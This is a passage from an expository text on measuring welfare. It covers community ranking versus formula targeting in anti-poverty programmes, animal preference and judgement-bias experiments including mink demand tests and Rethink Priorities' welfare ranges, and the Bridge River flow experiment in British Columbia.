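Some results do point to mistakes. The researchers had shuffled the cards, so households came up for ranking in random order. The first household ranked was 5.6 percentage points less likely to be misclassified than the last, although this could be chance (*p* = 0.11). Early in the meeting, villagers did slightly better than the formula even by the government's standard, which suggests that they got tired. In private, villagers also ranked households with a disabled or seriously ill member lower than their consumption implied, but the meetings made no clear adjustment for disability or illness, so they did not fully express the villagers'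 own views.

Other results are hard to explain as ignorance. Among households with the same formula score, those that consumed more still ranked higher in villagers' private rankings, so the rankings contained information about consumption that the formula lacked. Holding meetings in the afternoon raised the share of households represented by women by about ten percentage points but barely changed the rankings or their accuracy. The results would probably have varied more from group to group if confusion or a few loud voices had driven them.

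Alatas and colleagues conclude that villagers' different idea of poverty explains most of the gap, and they see no strong case for overruling it. I think this explanation is right for widows and large families. It is less secure for the other traits, because errors in the consumption survey would produce similar patterns. Such errors also inflate the figures in the last column of the table, because they make consumption seem less important to villagers than it was.

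### Burkina Faso

Community ranking did much worse in rural Burkina Faso when judged by consumption. In *Community-Based versus Statistical Targeting of Anti-Poverty Programs*, Hillebrecht, Klonner and colleagues studied a scheme that offered half-price health insurance to the poorest fifth of households in 36 villages and 22 neighbourhoods of a small town. In each community, residents elected three people who separately ranked every household. The researchers compared the results with lists they calculated from survey data using several formulas. Nobody used those lists in the field, so the comparison favours the formulas by assuming that officials would apply them honestly and competently.

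In town, community ranking put 23.8% of households in the wrong group, compared with 22.9% for the best formula and 35.4% for random selection. In the villages, the best formula had an error rate of 23.5%, and community ranking was no better than chance.

The rural informants chose about as consistently as those in town but gave weight to different things. A model using traits such as assets, age and health predicted the two sets of choices about equally well. A rural household in which half the members were 55 or older was 17 percentage points more likely to qualify than one with no older members, and a recent illness in the household head raised the chances by about a third. Both traits were associated with higher consumption in these villages, so giving them weight pulled the list away from the consumption-poor.

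Favouring the old and the sick seems sensible for health insurance. But the informants had heard that the aim was to find the poorest fifth, so a strict official could still say that they had used a different criterion.

Community ranking also cost far less, at $2,373 in total, compared with $83,713 for the best formula if all its data had to be collected. On those figures, community ranking does more for the consumption-poor per dollar as long as the programme spends less than about $46 per eligible household in the villages, or $1,028 in town.

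### Niger

*Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2018) reports a randomised trial in 318 villages in Niger. Much more money was at stake in this trial, as selected households received about $20 a month for two years. Some villages used a formula that predicts consumption, some used a formula that predicts food shortages, and the rest used rankings by three committees of villagers.

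The households that the consumption formula selected consumed 15% less than those the committees selected. On nearly every other measure, including food security, livestock, income and child malnutrition, the two groups were similar. The formula's advantage therefore depends on judging by consumption, which it was designed to predict. Schnitzer and Stoeffler (2024), in *Targeting Social Safety Nets*, found a similar pattern across nine programmes in the Sahel. Formulas were better at finding people with low consumption, but differed little from community ranking, or even from random selection, when judged by food security. In Cameroon, Stoeffler, Mills and del Ninno (2015), in *Reaching the Poor*, found that communities were bad at identifying households with low consumption and tended to pick those with few possessions and little human capital, such as education.

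Consumption can overstate the welfare of households with a sick member. Premand and Schnitzer's measure includes health spending, so a family that borrows to pay for treatment counts as better off than before the illness.

Two of the Indonesian findings did not carry over to Niger. Villagers were about equally satisfied with all the methods, and people who had missed out were less keen to reuse community ranking than to reuse formulas. There was also evidence of self-dealing. In two of the three committees, members' households were 14 and 20 percentage points more likely to make the list, even after the researchers accounted for their welfare. Averaging the three rankings reduced this advantage to about 8 points. Almost half of the villagers surveyed suspected committee members of trying to help themselves, which may explain why they liked the formulas. The larger payments may explain the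 self-dealing, though Niger differs from Indonesia in many other ways.

### How much neighbours know

The usual argument for community ranking is that neighbours notice when a family has just lost a harvest or a job, which a formula based on roofs and motorbikes does not capture. Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2025) tested this in Central Java in *How much do our neighbors really know?*. According to FKP Indonesia (2022), which hosted a seminar on the study, members of 300 families ranked one another by consumption, by neediness and by assets. A temporary setback affects some of these measures more than others, so well-informed neighbours should have adjusted their rankings for each one.

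Trachtman and colleagues found little evidence that neighbours knew about temporary setbacks. Participants choosing who should receive small cash payments relied mostly on how wealthy people seemed overall. In Niger, however, the formula was somewhat more likely than the committees to leave out poor households that had recently suffered a shock, so neighbours there may have known a little more about such setbacks.

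The Central Java result weakens the case for community ranking as a source of up-to-date information. It is consistent with the idea that villagers have their own concept of poverty, and may support it. If people judge by lasting wealth, their rankings will differ from a survey of recent spending however well they know their neighbours.

### Whether the poorest gain the most

Even a perfect list of the poorest households would not show where money does the most good. Suppose a very poor family spends a $100 payment on $100 worth of food, while a slightly better-off family with some land would use it to buy goats and gain $150. The sum rule favours the second family. The payment does more good for the first family only if a dollar gained there counts for more than one and a half times as much as a dollar gained by the second.

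Economists usually assume an answer to this question when they compare ways of choosing recipients, but the trial in Niger provides some evidence. Premand and Schnitzer surveyed households three to five months after the payments began and found that food security improved most among those the consumption formula had selected. This gives some support to consumption, because food security is a separate measure and the groups had looked similar on it beforehand. But the finding covers only one kind of benefit in the first few months.

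### Households with no data

Both formulas and meetings need a list of households to start from. In Indonesia and Niger, the researchers visited every home, which few governments can afford. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of the registries that low- and middle-income countries use for proxy means tests. The median registry covered 21% of households, and coverage ranged from under 1% in Belize to over 99% in Argentina.

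Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues treat coverage as something a government chooses, like the size of the payment. They simulated a programme with survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households, assuming it costs $13 to survey a household and $100 to pay one. The programme started with data on 20% of households and enough money to pay 5%. Whether the next dollar should go to surveys or to payments depended on the welfare function.

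In one version, the planner counts how many households below the poverty line get paid, giving each the same weight. The starting mix of surveys and payments is then about right. In the other version, the planner applies to consumption the kind of curve that Layard and Oparina fitted to life satisfaction, with *α*, the strength of the preference for helping the worst off, set to 3. If one household consumes half as much as another, a small payment to it is then worth eight times as much. Finding the very poorest becomes much more valuable, so the planner should move money from payments to surveys. The choice of *α*, even when made for convenience, therefore also determines how many people the government has data on.

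The main version of the simulation assigns the average predicted consumption to households with no data, and an alternative version puts them at the back of the queue. Both versions give the same result at the starting point, where the programme has data on 20% of households and can pay only 5%. As long as at least a quarter of the surveyed households have predicted consumption below the average, surveyed households take every place, and the other 80% of households get nothing, however poor they are.

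Mobile-phone records are a cheaper way to fill the gaps. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict poverty from phone use in Bangladesh, where they also surveyed the consumption of 5,000 households. They used data from Togo to check whether the lessons applied elsewhere. The proxy means test was the most accurate method. Targeting by phone records did more good per dollar when the budget was small compared with the number of households to screen, and they estimate that it would be the best choice for social assistance programmes in up to 30% of countries. But a family without a phone leaves no records, and it may well be poorer than its neighbours. At a village meeting, people can point out that a household is missing from the list, as the Indonesian facilitators asked them to do.

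### What more villages would not settle

The experiment randomly chose which Indonesian villages held meetings, so the meetings very probably caused the drop in complaints, and there is reasonable evidence that they also caused the extra errors. Repeating the experiment in ten times as many villages would measure the three-point gap more precisely, but it would not show whether those three points are really errors. Someone who believes that a widow is worse off than a married man with the same spending would look at the households that account for the gap and conclude that the villagers had chosen well.

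## What experiments with animals reveal about their priorities

A mink can't explain its choices the way the Indonesian villagers could explain their wealth rankings, but a researcher can count how often it pushes through one door and ignores another. Researchers have three main ways to learn from such behaviour. Choice tests record which of several things an animal takes. Demand tests make a thing harder to reach and record how long the animal keeps trying. Judgement-bias tests use responses to an ambiguous signal to estimate an animal's mood.

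### Choosing between options

In a choice test, the researcher gives an animal equally easy access to two or more options and records which it goes to. *To swim or not to swim* (Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) reviews an experiment in which Warburton and Mason gave mink a choice of food, a water bath, company and a toy. Six mink could see signs of each option from where they chose. For another six, the options were further away and behind screens. Both groups preferred food, but the mink that could not see the toy were less interested in it, so the ranking depended partly on what was in view.

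A choice test shows how an animal ranks its options but not how strongly it prefers one to another. A hungry mink that picks food over water may want the water almost as much or hardly at all. The preferred option may also be poor, because the animal can only choose from what the researcher has provided.

Animals also choose things that harm them, as dogs do when they eat chocolate. In a milder case, Vinke and colleagues report that animals deprived of play ate more sugar and gained weight, and that morphine counteracted the extra sugar intake. One explanation is that play releases the body's own opioids, and the animals ate more sugar to make up for the missing reward. Someone who looked only at what they ate would mistake a lack of play for a need for sugar.

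*Cognitive Bias in Adult Zebrafish (Danio rerio)*, a review of research on fish, notes that animals choose according to present circumstances and cannot predict long-term results, which limits what their choices can show about their welfare. Some neuroscientists distinguish "wanting", the drive to seek something out, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. A choice is direct evidence only of wanting, but liking is what matters in many theories of welfare.

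### Raising the price

Demand tests measure how strongly an animal prefers one option to another, which choice tests don't. For example, a researcher might let a mink reach a pool and a box of toys through separate doors, and make both doors heavier each week.

| Weight on each door | Visits to pool | Visits to toys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 kg | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 kg | 36 | 20 |
| 1 kg | 32 | 10 |

With light doors, the toys and the pool look equally attractive. Each doubling of the door's weight halves visits to the toys but reduces visits to the pool by only about a tenth. Economists call this sensitivity the elasticity of demand. It is the slope of the line when door weight and visits are both plotted on logarithmic scales, and it is −1 for the toys and about −0.16 for the pool. A value near zero means the animal keeps visiting as the door gets heavier, much as people keep buying bread when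 its price goes up.

*Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, 2001) applied the method to a public dispute. Opponents of fur farming said that caged mink were frustrated because they could not swim, hunt or patrol a territory. Others cited the animals' good health and breeding success as evidence that they had adapted to cages.

*The welfare of fur-farmed mink* describes an experiment in which eight male and eight female mink each lived in an ordinary farm cage with seven extra compartments. One gave access to a pool 1.5 metres long with 20 centimetres of water. Five others held a raised platform, a nest box of hay, toys, a plastic tunnel, and novel objects such as traffic cones, which the researchers changed daily. The last was empty, to show how much the mink valued extra space alone. The researchers increased the weight added to the compartment doors in weekly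 steps, from zero to 1.25 kg.

The researchers calculated the value of each compartment in four ways:

- the elasticity of demand;
- the reservation price, which is the heaviest door a mink would push to get in;
- total expenditure, which combines the number of visits with the weight pushed each time;
- consumer surplus, the area under the demand curve, which represents how much more the animal would have paid than it had to.

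The pool ranked first on all four measures. According to Science News' *Consumer survey*, the mink pushed 17% more weight in total to reach it than to reach the hay, which ranked second. All four measures come from the same record of visits, so their agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Counting visits can also mislead. In an earlier experiment by Cooper and Mason, mink visited less often as access took more effort but swam more on each visit.

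Mason and colleagues therefore added a check that did not depend on visits. They blocked 14 of the mink from one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine.

| Blocked for 24 hours | Change in cortisol |
|---|---|
| Food | 50% higher |
| Pool | 34% higher |
| Hay nest | No increase |
| Empty compartment | No increase |

The pool mattered more to the mink than the hay or the space, according to both the ranking from the doors and the hormone measurements. The manuscript also treats the responses to losing food and losing the pool as indistinguishable, which is less secure. The test value it reports for the difference (*t* = 2.47) would normally count as significant with 14 animals, so either the number is a misprint or the mink did react more strongly to losing food. Cortisol also helps fuel movement, and the mink whose cortisol rose most without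 the pool tended to be those whose activity rose most.

### Whether mink need to swim

Later experiments gave less consistent results. Vinke and colleagues, including Cooper from the original team, describe one in which stress hormones rose after researchers blocked access to the pool, peaked in the second week and then fell. In another, mink scrabbled to get back in, but their stress hormones did not rise significantly. Mink like to drink from a pool, so some may have drunk less when they lost it, and drinking less can itself raise cortisol. Blocking any familiar door might also be stressful, although the mink in the 2001 experiment had no such reaction to losing the hay nest or the empty compartment.

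A harder problem is that every mink in these experiments had already used a pool. Most studies found that mink that had never had a pool did no more repetitive pacing, which often indicates poor welfare, than mink that had one. Vinke and colleagues conclude that mink probably want to swim because they have done it before, not because they have an inborn need. If so, taking a pool away causes stress, but never providing one may not. The evidence about mink that never had a pool is weaker, because most of the studies used adults, whose pacing habits may already have formed. Young mink with a pool also played more than those without one. If welfare includes pleasure as well as the absence of distress, a pool could improve a mink's life even if the mink would not have missed it.

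Averages also hide large differences between animals. For some mink, or at some times, a pool was an obstacle. In one study, 14 of 40 mink with a pool never went in. When researchers let mink reach their food only by crossing water, the animals crossed less often and scratched at the entrance to a closed dry tunnel.

The pool's top ranking also depended on the alternatives offered. Hansen and Jensen had mink press a lever between 5 and 60 times for access to a pool or a running wheel, and demand for the two was equally inelastic. Free access to one did not reduce demand for the other, so the mink did not treat them as substitutes. Mason and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that their mink wanted to swim, but it did not include a wheel, so it cannot show what mink want most.

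### Estimating mood from an ambiguous signal

A demand test measures how much an animal wants something, not how the animal is faring overall. Judgement-bias tests are meant to measure overall welfare. They build on the finding that people with mood disorders tend to interpret ambiguous words and faces more negatively.

*The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Davidson, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes the first animal version of a test of decision-making under ambiguity, which Harding and colleagues published in 2004. Rats learned to press a lever for food when they heard one tone and to leave it alone when they heard another, because pressing it then set off a burst of white noise. The researchers then played tones in between to see whether the rats would press, as if expecting food, or hold back, as if expecting noise. Rats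 from unpredictable housing, which the researchers designed to put them in a bad mood, pressed more slowly and tended to press less often.

A sluggish rat would look pessimistic in this test whatever its mood. Other versions, such as the one in *Cognitive bias in animal behavior science*, require the animal to act whichever reward it expects. The animal goes left after a low tone to get a large reward and right after a high tone to get a small one, and the researcher records which way it goes after a tone between the two.

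*Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) combined 71 studies of 22 species. Animals in better conditions gave more optimistic responses, but the overall effect was small. It was larger when the analysis excluded responses to the tones or other cues the animals had been trained on. That makes sense, because an animal that has learned what a cue means has little to interpret.

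Null results from judgement bias tests are hard to interpret. In *Effects of enrichment removal on cognitive judgement bias of mice*, researchers took away the items that made the mice's cages more interesting and tried two versions of the test. Neither showed a significant change. The mice may not have minded the loss, or they may have minded and the tests failed to detect it. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* proposes a rival explanation for positive results. An experience may shift how strongly animals respond along the whole range of cues, in which case a "pessimistic" response need not reflect an emotion.

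Research on dogs has similar problems. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* (Gazzano, Ciurli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies, 28 of which timed how quickly dogs approached places located between a spot they had learned was good and one they had learned was bad. Some treatments, including the hormone oxytocin and scent games, changed the results. But dogs often scored differently when retested, and the scores agreed only partly with other signs of welfare. Among 16 laboratory Labradors, skill at spatial learning accounted for 56% of the variation in approach times, so a slow approach may reflect poor learning rather than unhappiness.

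Researchers can check the test on people, who, unlike animals, can also describe how they feel. Davidson and colleagues asked 516 adults in the UK to judge whether a striped patch leaned left or right. A correct answer earned a nominal £4 for one direction and £1 for the other, and some patches were so close to vertical that people could only guess. Participants who reported more anxiety or depression guessed the £4 direction less often. A statistical model of their choices and reaction times suggested that the bias arose while they were judging the patch rather than before they saw it.

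This supports the basic idea, but the link is weak. In the earlier study that Davidson and colleagues used to plan theirs, the correlation with depression scores was −0.13, so depression accounted for less than 2% of the differences between people. Researchers can detect an effect of that size in large groups, but they could infer very little about a single hen's mood from her score.

### Comparing a hen with a pig

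Even perfect versions of these tests would not show how to compare welfare between species, which a welfare function covering several species requires. Suppose a 2 kg hen will push a 1 kg door to reach a perch, and a 100 kg pig will push a 20 kg door to reach straw. The pig pushes 20 times as much weight, but the hen pushes more relative to its body weight (50% against 20%). Neither figure establishes whether the hen would lose more welfare without the perch than the pig would without the straw.

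*Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2022) traces the problem to the fact that animals may differ both in how they feel and in how their feelings affect what researchers measure. If one mink has twice the cortisol of another, it may be more distressed, or it may produce more cortisol for the same distress. Researchers can get round this by assuming that feelings affect the measurement in the same way in both animals. That is plausible for two hens of the same breed but much less so for a hen and a pig.

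In the UK, *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (2025) scores the welfare effects of a policy from 0 to 100, then uses a survey of food shoppers to put a price on higher scores for six types of farm animal, including hens and pigs. This gives officials a common unit, but shoppers' feelings about the animals determine how much a higher score is worth.

### Welfare ranges

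The research organisation Rethink Priorities has tried to base the exchange rate on animals' capacity for welfare. A team led by the philosopher Bob Fischer defined an animal's "welfare range" as the difference between the best and worst states it can be in at a given time. They assumed that welfare consists entirely of pleasure and pain, and that equal amounts count equally whoever feels them. A species' weight is its range relative to the human range. Unlike the normalised scores that Fleurbaey and Leppanen reject, welfare ranges keep the differences in capacity between species.

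Nobody can measure the intensity of a hen's pain directly, so the team started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals learn and choose between options. From these theories they listed over 100 traits that might vary with the intensity of those feelings, including parental care, a self-concept and reversal learning, which is the ability to stop a response that used to bring a reward. They searched the scientific literature for each trait in 11 farmed species and mostly recorded it as present, absent or unknown.

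Several models turned these records into ranges, and simulations combined the models. The team then adjusted the results for the chance that the species feels anything. They also used the speed at which a flickering light starts to look steady to account for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than people do. They gave that measure only partial weight because they saw about a 40% chance that it roughly tracks the pace of experience.

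| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

A value of 1 equals the human welfare range. Based on the median estimates, a pig that loses a tenth of its welfare range is about 1.6 times as badly off as a chicken that loses a tenth of its own.

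An example from Rethink Priorities shows how the weights would be used in a decision. Suppose a hen in a conventional cage is halfway between neutral welfare and the worst she could experience, and a hen in a cage-free barn is a quarter of the way. Moving a hen to the barn then improves her welfare by a quarter of the negative half of her welfare range. If her range is 10% of a human's and both ranges are symmetrical around zero, a year in the barn instead of the cage is worth 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 years of healthy human life. For forty hens, the gain would equal one year of healthy human life.

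If we use the median for chickens instead of 10%, it takes about 12 hens. With the 95th percentile it takes about 5, and with the 5th, 2,000. The result also depends on the assumption of symmetry. If people range from −50 to 50 and hens from −9 to 1 (instead of −5 to 5), the gain rises from 0.025 to 0.045, although the hens' total range is still 10% of people's.

The "half" and "a quarter" in this example are also assumptions. A demand test could show that hens work hard to leave a cage, but not how far life in the cage is from the worst state a hen can be in. Behavioural experiments and welfare ranges together therefore do not yet give a complete measurement.

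### Objections to the ranges

Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories. Rejecting the idea that only they matter, as many people do, would therefore probably change the estimated differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten. Even a factor of five, however, would be enough to reverse many spending decisions.

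Another objection is that the traits may not show how intensely an animal feels. An animal that is slow at reversal learning may still feel a burn as sharply as a fast learner. Marking a trait as present or absent also gives a hen's care for her chicks the same credit as human parenting. Rethink Priorities accepts that the traits are coarse and that nobody knows their relative importance.

Gaps in the research also affect the scores. The team counted missing evidence against a species, and they suspect that carp and salmon score below pigs and chickens largely because scientists have studied fish less. Bees score higher than salmon, which the team finds implausible but saw no principled way to correct. A species can thus get less weight in the welfare function for lack of data, just as an unsurveyed village does. But researchers seldom publish evidence that an animal lacks a trait, which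 biases the scores upward. Rethink Priorities thinks this might justify cutting the estimates by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%.

The choice of models matters at least as much. The 5th percentile for pigs is 0.005 with a model based on the number of neurons and 0.20 without it. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, which asks what AI systems should learn about the importance of animals, considers setting an animal's weight equal to its number of neurons raised to some power *n*. A species with a thousandth as many neurons as humans would get a weight of 0.001 if *n* is 1, about 0.03 if *n* is 0.5, and 1 if *n* is 0. The author thinks it only slightly more likely than not that *n* is below 1. A colleague puts a human's weight at anywhere from 1 to about 100,000 times a chicken's.

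The team turned the project into a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, in 2024. Fischer writes in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method did not change. He also stands by the main result, which is that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than human pain. The book gives revised estimates of about 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens and 0.24 for carp. Pigs now count for only about 1.1 times as much as chickens, and the weight on carp has nearly tripled.

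Rethink Priorities calls its estimates placeholders and says it has no independent way to check them. Mason and colleagues could compare their ranking with cortisol, but no equivalent measurement exists for the ratio between a hen's pain and a pig's. The ranges are useful for finding decisions that stay the same across all the estimates, but when a decision changes somewhere between 5 hens and 2,000, they mainly show how little is known about the ratio.

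### Whether the animals take part

If residents supply weights for a welfare function when they answer a survey about fish and irrigation, a mink seems to do the same when it pushes a door. The mink's behaviour determines the ranking, so people cannot decide the result in advance. The results surprised those who thought that healthy, fertile mink had no unmet wants. A demand test may be more trustworthy than a survey in one respect, because the mink has to make a real effort while a survey respondent offers only hypothetical money.

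However, researchers decide almost everything else. They choose which animals to test, what goes in the compartments, whether the animals must push a heavy door or press a lever, and which measure of value to report. A mink cannot point out that there is no running wheel, as an Indonesian villager could point out that a household was missing from the cards. A mink that stays out of the pool may be frightened, uninterested or tired, and it cannot explain its refusal as a survey respondent who objects to pricing nature can. Researchers also decide how to treat the 14 of 40 mink that never swam, since an average mostly reflects the majority that did.

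These tests are therefore a narrow form of elicitation. The animals provide information about only one of the five choices, the weights, and only for goods within their own lives. Calling the tests participation suggests a degree of control that the animals do not have. The tests are mainly useful as a check on people who speak for animals, such as campaigners and farmers, because a hen's behaviour can be evidence against what they say about her.

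An animal has more control when its choice decides what it gets. During the experiment, a mink that pushed the door got to swim. A farm that built pools and left the doors open would let each mink keep choosing, including those that prefer to stay dry, but someone would still have to decide that the pools were worth building.

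## A 26-year river experiment that tested a chosen objective

On the lower Bridge River in British Columbia, planners chose one number to represent the river's health, asked experts how that number would respond to more water, and then changed the flow. Biologists monitored the river from 1996 to 2021. Managers often propose experiments like this but rarely finish them, so the Bridge River offers an unusual chance to compare predictions about a river with later measurements.

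### A river with one per cent of its water

Before the Terzaghi Dam was built in the mid-twentieth century, the river carried an average of 100 cubic metres of water per second (m³/s) and more than 900 at its peak. The dam diverted all of this water into a neighbouring valley to generate electricity, leaving more than 3 km of channel below it dry. Groundwater and small streams added a little water farther down, but the average flow 10 km below the dam was only 1.2 m³/s.

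The valley is in the territory of the St’át’imc, an Indigenous nation whose families fished there for Chinook, the largest Pacific salmon. *Fishing for the good life* (Moritz, 2020), an anthropology thesis, records St’át’imc accounts of Chinook that weighed 70 to 80 pounds. Elders remember the valley as a land of plenty, and one told Moritz it had become "a food desert".

In 1991 and 1992, high inflows forced the dam's owner, the public utility BC Hydro, to spill water. The spills stranded fish and washed away the gravel they spawn in, and the federal fisheries department brought charges. According to *Water for Power, Water for Nature* (Mattison, Nowlan and colleagues, 2014), BC Hydro agreed to release water continuously in a 1998 settlement that ended eight years of litigation and research. The agreed average of 3 m³/s was a compromise. The dam has no power station of its own, and water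 released there does not reach the stations in the next valley.

### Choosing one number for the river

A 13-person committee representing residents, environmental groups, BC Hydro and government agencies met between 1999 and 2001 to plan how to run the dams in the longer term. It used a procedure called structured decision-making, in which participants first state their objectives and choose an indicator for each. They then list the options, and experts estimate how each would affect each indicator. Finally, the participants compare them, judge which trade-offs are worth making, and choose an option.

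In *Using Expert Judgment and Stakeholder Values to Evaluate Adaptive Management Options*, Failing, Horn and Higgins (2004) describe their analysis for the committee. They rejected a formula combining all the objectives into one score because they thought it would be unwieldy and hard for participants to follow. Instead, they plotted each option's yearly cost in dollars against the kilograms of young salmon and trout it would leave in the river each autumn.

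The weight of young fish was a proxy for the condition of the whole river. People cared about salmon, and biologists assumed that more young fish would mean better habitat. They also assumed that even a few spawning adults would produce enough young to fill the available space, so a change in the total weight would reflect river conditions rather than a shortage of adults. The committee put off considering recreation, scenery and wildlife until the final choice of a permanent flow. It thought it very unlikely that any of the test flows would cause irreversible harm.

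Early in the process, participants had to say how much a kilogram of extra fish would be worth. Their answers ranged from $90 to $35,000. Most found the question meaningless or even mildly offensive, and Failing and colleagues decided not to use the results. Later, the same people unanimously refused to include a flow of 9 m³/s, which would have cost an expected $1,400 per kilogram of extra fish. Choosing between real options was evidently easier than naming a dollar value. But we can infer less from that choice about how much they valued the fish, because they had other objections to the flow, including possible damage to riverside plants and wildlife.

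### Two predictions and the experts' odds

Biologists agreed that the number of young fish depended on the area of riverbed under water and the quality of that habitat. They also roughly agreed on how much more of the bed each release would cover. They disagreed about habitat quality, and standard habitat models explained only about half of the variation in fish density.

Under one hypothesis, "High Good", habitat quality would stay the same at any flow, so fish numbers would increase in proportion to the wetted area. Under the rival hypothesis, "Low Good", releases above about 1 m³/s would make the steep, narrow channel too fast for small fish. Reservoir water was also expected to be about 2°C colder than the river in the growing season and 2°C warmer in autumn and early winter. In the worst case, any release would reduce the number of fish.

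Two experts, one from the fisheries department and one from BC Hydro, estimated the total weight of fish at four flows under each hypothesis, giving a best guess and a range they were 90% sure of. One thought that at 9 m³/s, even if "High Good" was true, the total would probably be between 900 and 1,700 kg, compared with about 640 kg with no release. Some participants had been imagining a tenfold increase.

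The experts then gave the odds that each hypothesis was true and the chance that an experiment would identify the right one. They favoured "Low Good", but not strongly enough to make a test pointless. An example with invented figures shows how these judgements determine what an experiment is worth. Suppose "Low Good" has a probability of 60%, and the two flows would produce these amounts of fish:

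| Flow | If "Low Good" is true | If "High Good" is true | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m³/s | 1,000 kg | 900 kg | 960 kg |
| 6 m³/s | 600 kg | 1,300 kg | 880 kg |

Without an experiment, a planner who wants the most fish picks 1 m³/s and expects 960 kg. If an experiment has an 80% chance of identifying the true hypothesis and the planner follows its result, the expected amount rises to 0.48 × 1,000 + 0.08 × 900 + 0.32 × 1,300 + 0.12 × 600 = 1,040 kg. The experiment is therefore worth 80 kg of fish a year, which the planner can compare with its cost. A perfect experiment would be worth 160 kg, and one no better than a coin toss would be worth nothing.

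In the actual analysis, 1 m³/s was the best fixed flow, with the highest expected weight of fish and the lowest cost. It had a 90% chance of producing between 500 and 1,200 kg. Running an experiment first raised that range to between 800 and 1,400 kg. All the participants preferred the experiment, although it would cost $800,000 a year more than keeping the release at 3 m³/s. Failing and colleagues acknowledge that two experts who had worked closely together may have understated the uncertainty.

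### What happened when the flow changed

The original plan was to release 0, 3, 1 and 6 m³/s in turn, for four years each. The trial at 3 m³/s lasted 11 years instead, and the trial at 1 m³/s never took place. In 2016, problems with BC Hydro's storage and generating equipment forced it to release far more water for three years, and the biologists treated this as an additional trial.

| Years | Average release | Young salmon and trout |
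|---|---|---|
| 1996–1999 | None | Already dense where there was water |
| 2000–2010 | 3 m³/s | Quickly colonised the dry reach; little change in the total farther down; Chinook fell |
| 2011–2015 | 6 m³/s | Total still high; Chinook still low |
| 2016–2018 | Much higher, with four times the previous summer flow | Trout and coho salmon fell sharply |
| 2019–2021 | 6 m³/s, with some higher flows | Total still low |

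Each September, crews closed off nearly 50 sites with nets, stunned the fish with an electric current and counted them. They repeated this several times at each site and used the shrinking catches to estimate how many fish they had missed. They did not sample the lowest 19 km, almost half of the river below the dam, because it was hard to reach.

The biologists plotted total fish weight against average flow in June and July and got a dome-shaped curve that peaked at the lower summer flows. Most of the gain came from putting water back into the dry reach. Beyond that, more water did little good, and the highest flows did harm. Large boulders create pockets of slow water where small fish can feed, but flows above about 10 m³/s cover many of the boulders. The high water probably also swept away eggs and newly hatched trout.

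The dome supports the experts' preferred hypothesis, although the total fell less steeply than "Low Good" had predicted. The clear evidence, however, came from the equipment failure. The total had responded only weakly to the flows that BC Hydro released on purpose, so without the accident, even two decades of monitoring might not have settled the question. The 1 m³/s flow that the analysis had favoured has still not been tested.

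More detailed predictions were less accurate. The measurements did not support the habitat models. The experts had expected fast, cloudy water to slow the fish's growth, but fish were larger in the high-flow years, partly because fewer fish were competing for food. The river got warmer in autumn, as predicted, but not colder in summer. Experts who predict a total correctly may therefore do so partly by luck, or because their errors cancel out.

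The last trial raises doubts about using the dome to choose a flow. BC Hydro released about the same amount of water in 2019–2021 as in 2011–2015, but there were far fewer fish. A shortage of spawning adults doesn't seem to explain this for coho, since more returned than during the high flows (an average of 665, compared with 364). For trout, a shortage can't be ruled out because nobody had counted the adults. The high water may also have changed the riverbed in some lasting way. Whatever the cause, the number of fish depended on what had happened in earlier years as well as on the current flow. Biologists also had to compare the river with itself at different times, which makes it harder to rule out other causes.

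### Losses that the total did not show

Chinook declined during the first trial and never recovered. Water from the reservoir probably caused the decline by keeping the river warmer in autumn, when Chinook eggs lie in the gravel. The young then emerged too early and either died or left the river. For the second trial, BC Hydro cut its autumn releases to let the water cool, but this lowered the temperature by only about 0.5°C.

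A planner looking only at the total weight of fish would have missed this decline, because the total counts a kilogram of trout the same as a kilogram of Chinook, and trout were the most common. Suppose trout increase by 100 kg and Chinook fall by 40 kg. The total rises by 60 kg, but if a kilogram of Chinook counts three times as much, the weighted total falls by 20. The committee had avoided a formula with explicit weights, but its indicator still counted a kilogram of every species equally. This suited the St’át’imc badly because Chinook mattered especially to them.

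The indicator also had low validity as a measure of the river's health. Before the first release, the stretches that still had some water held more young salmon and trout than is normal for streams in western North America, yet the river had lost about 99% of its flow and few people would call it healthy. Counting fish below the dam also could not measure the loss of the spawning grounds above it, which adult salmon could no longer reach.

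Local First Nations were not active participants at the start. Mattison and colleagues report that the St’át’imc attended some of the committee's meetings as observers, while separately negotiating with BC Hydro over past damage. As the trial at 3 m³/s was ending, a new working group that included them reviewed the results. The list of values had grown by then, and besides the fish counts the group could consider the algae and insects that had colonised the dry reach within a month and the young cottonwoods growing along the banks. It recommended 6 m³/s, partly to learn more about how the river responded, and local communities supported the choice.

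The earlier analysis gave little reason to choose 6 m³/s over 1 m³/s, because the higher flow was predicted to produce fewer fish and cost more. The choice can be reasonable if other values are counted too. Suppose flows of 1, 3 and 6 m³/s score 10, 9 and 7 for fish, and 2, 5 and 8 for everything else people value about a living river. On fish alone, 1 m³/s ranks first, but with both scores added the totals are 12, 14 and 15, so 6 m³/s does. If fish count twice as much as the rest, 3 m³/s ranks first, and 1 m³/s does so only if fish count more than three times as much. These scores are invented, and including the cost of lost electricity could reverse the order again.

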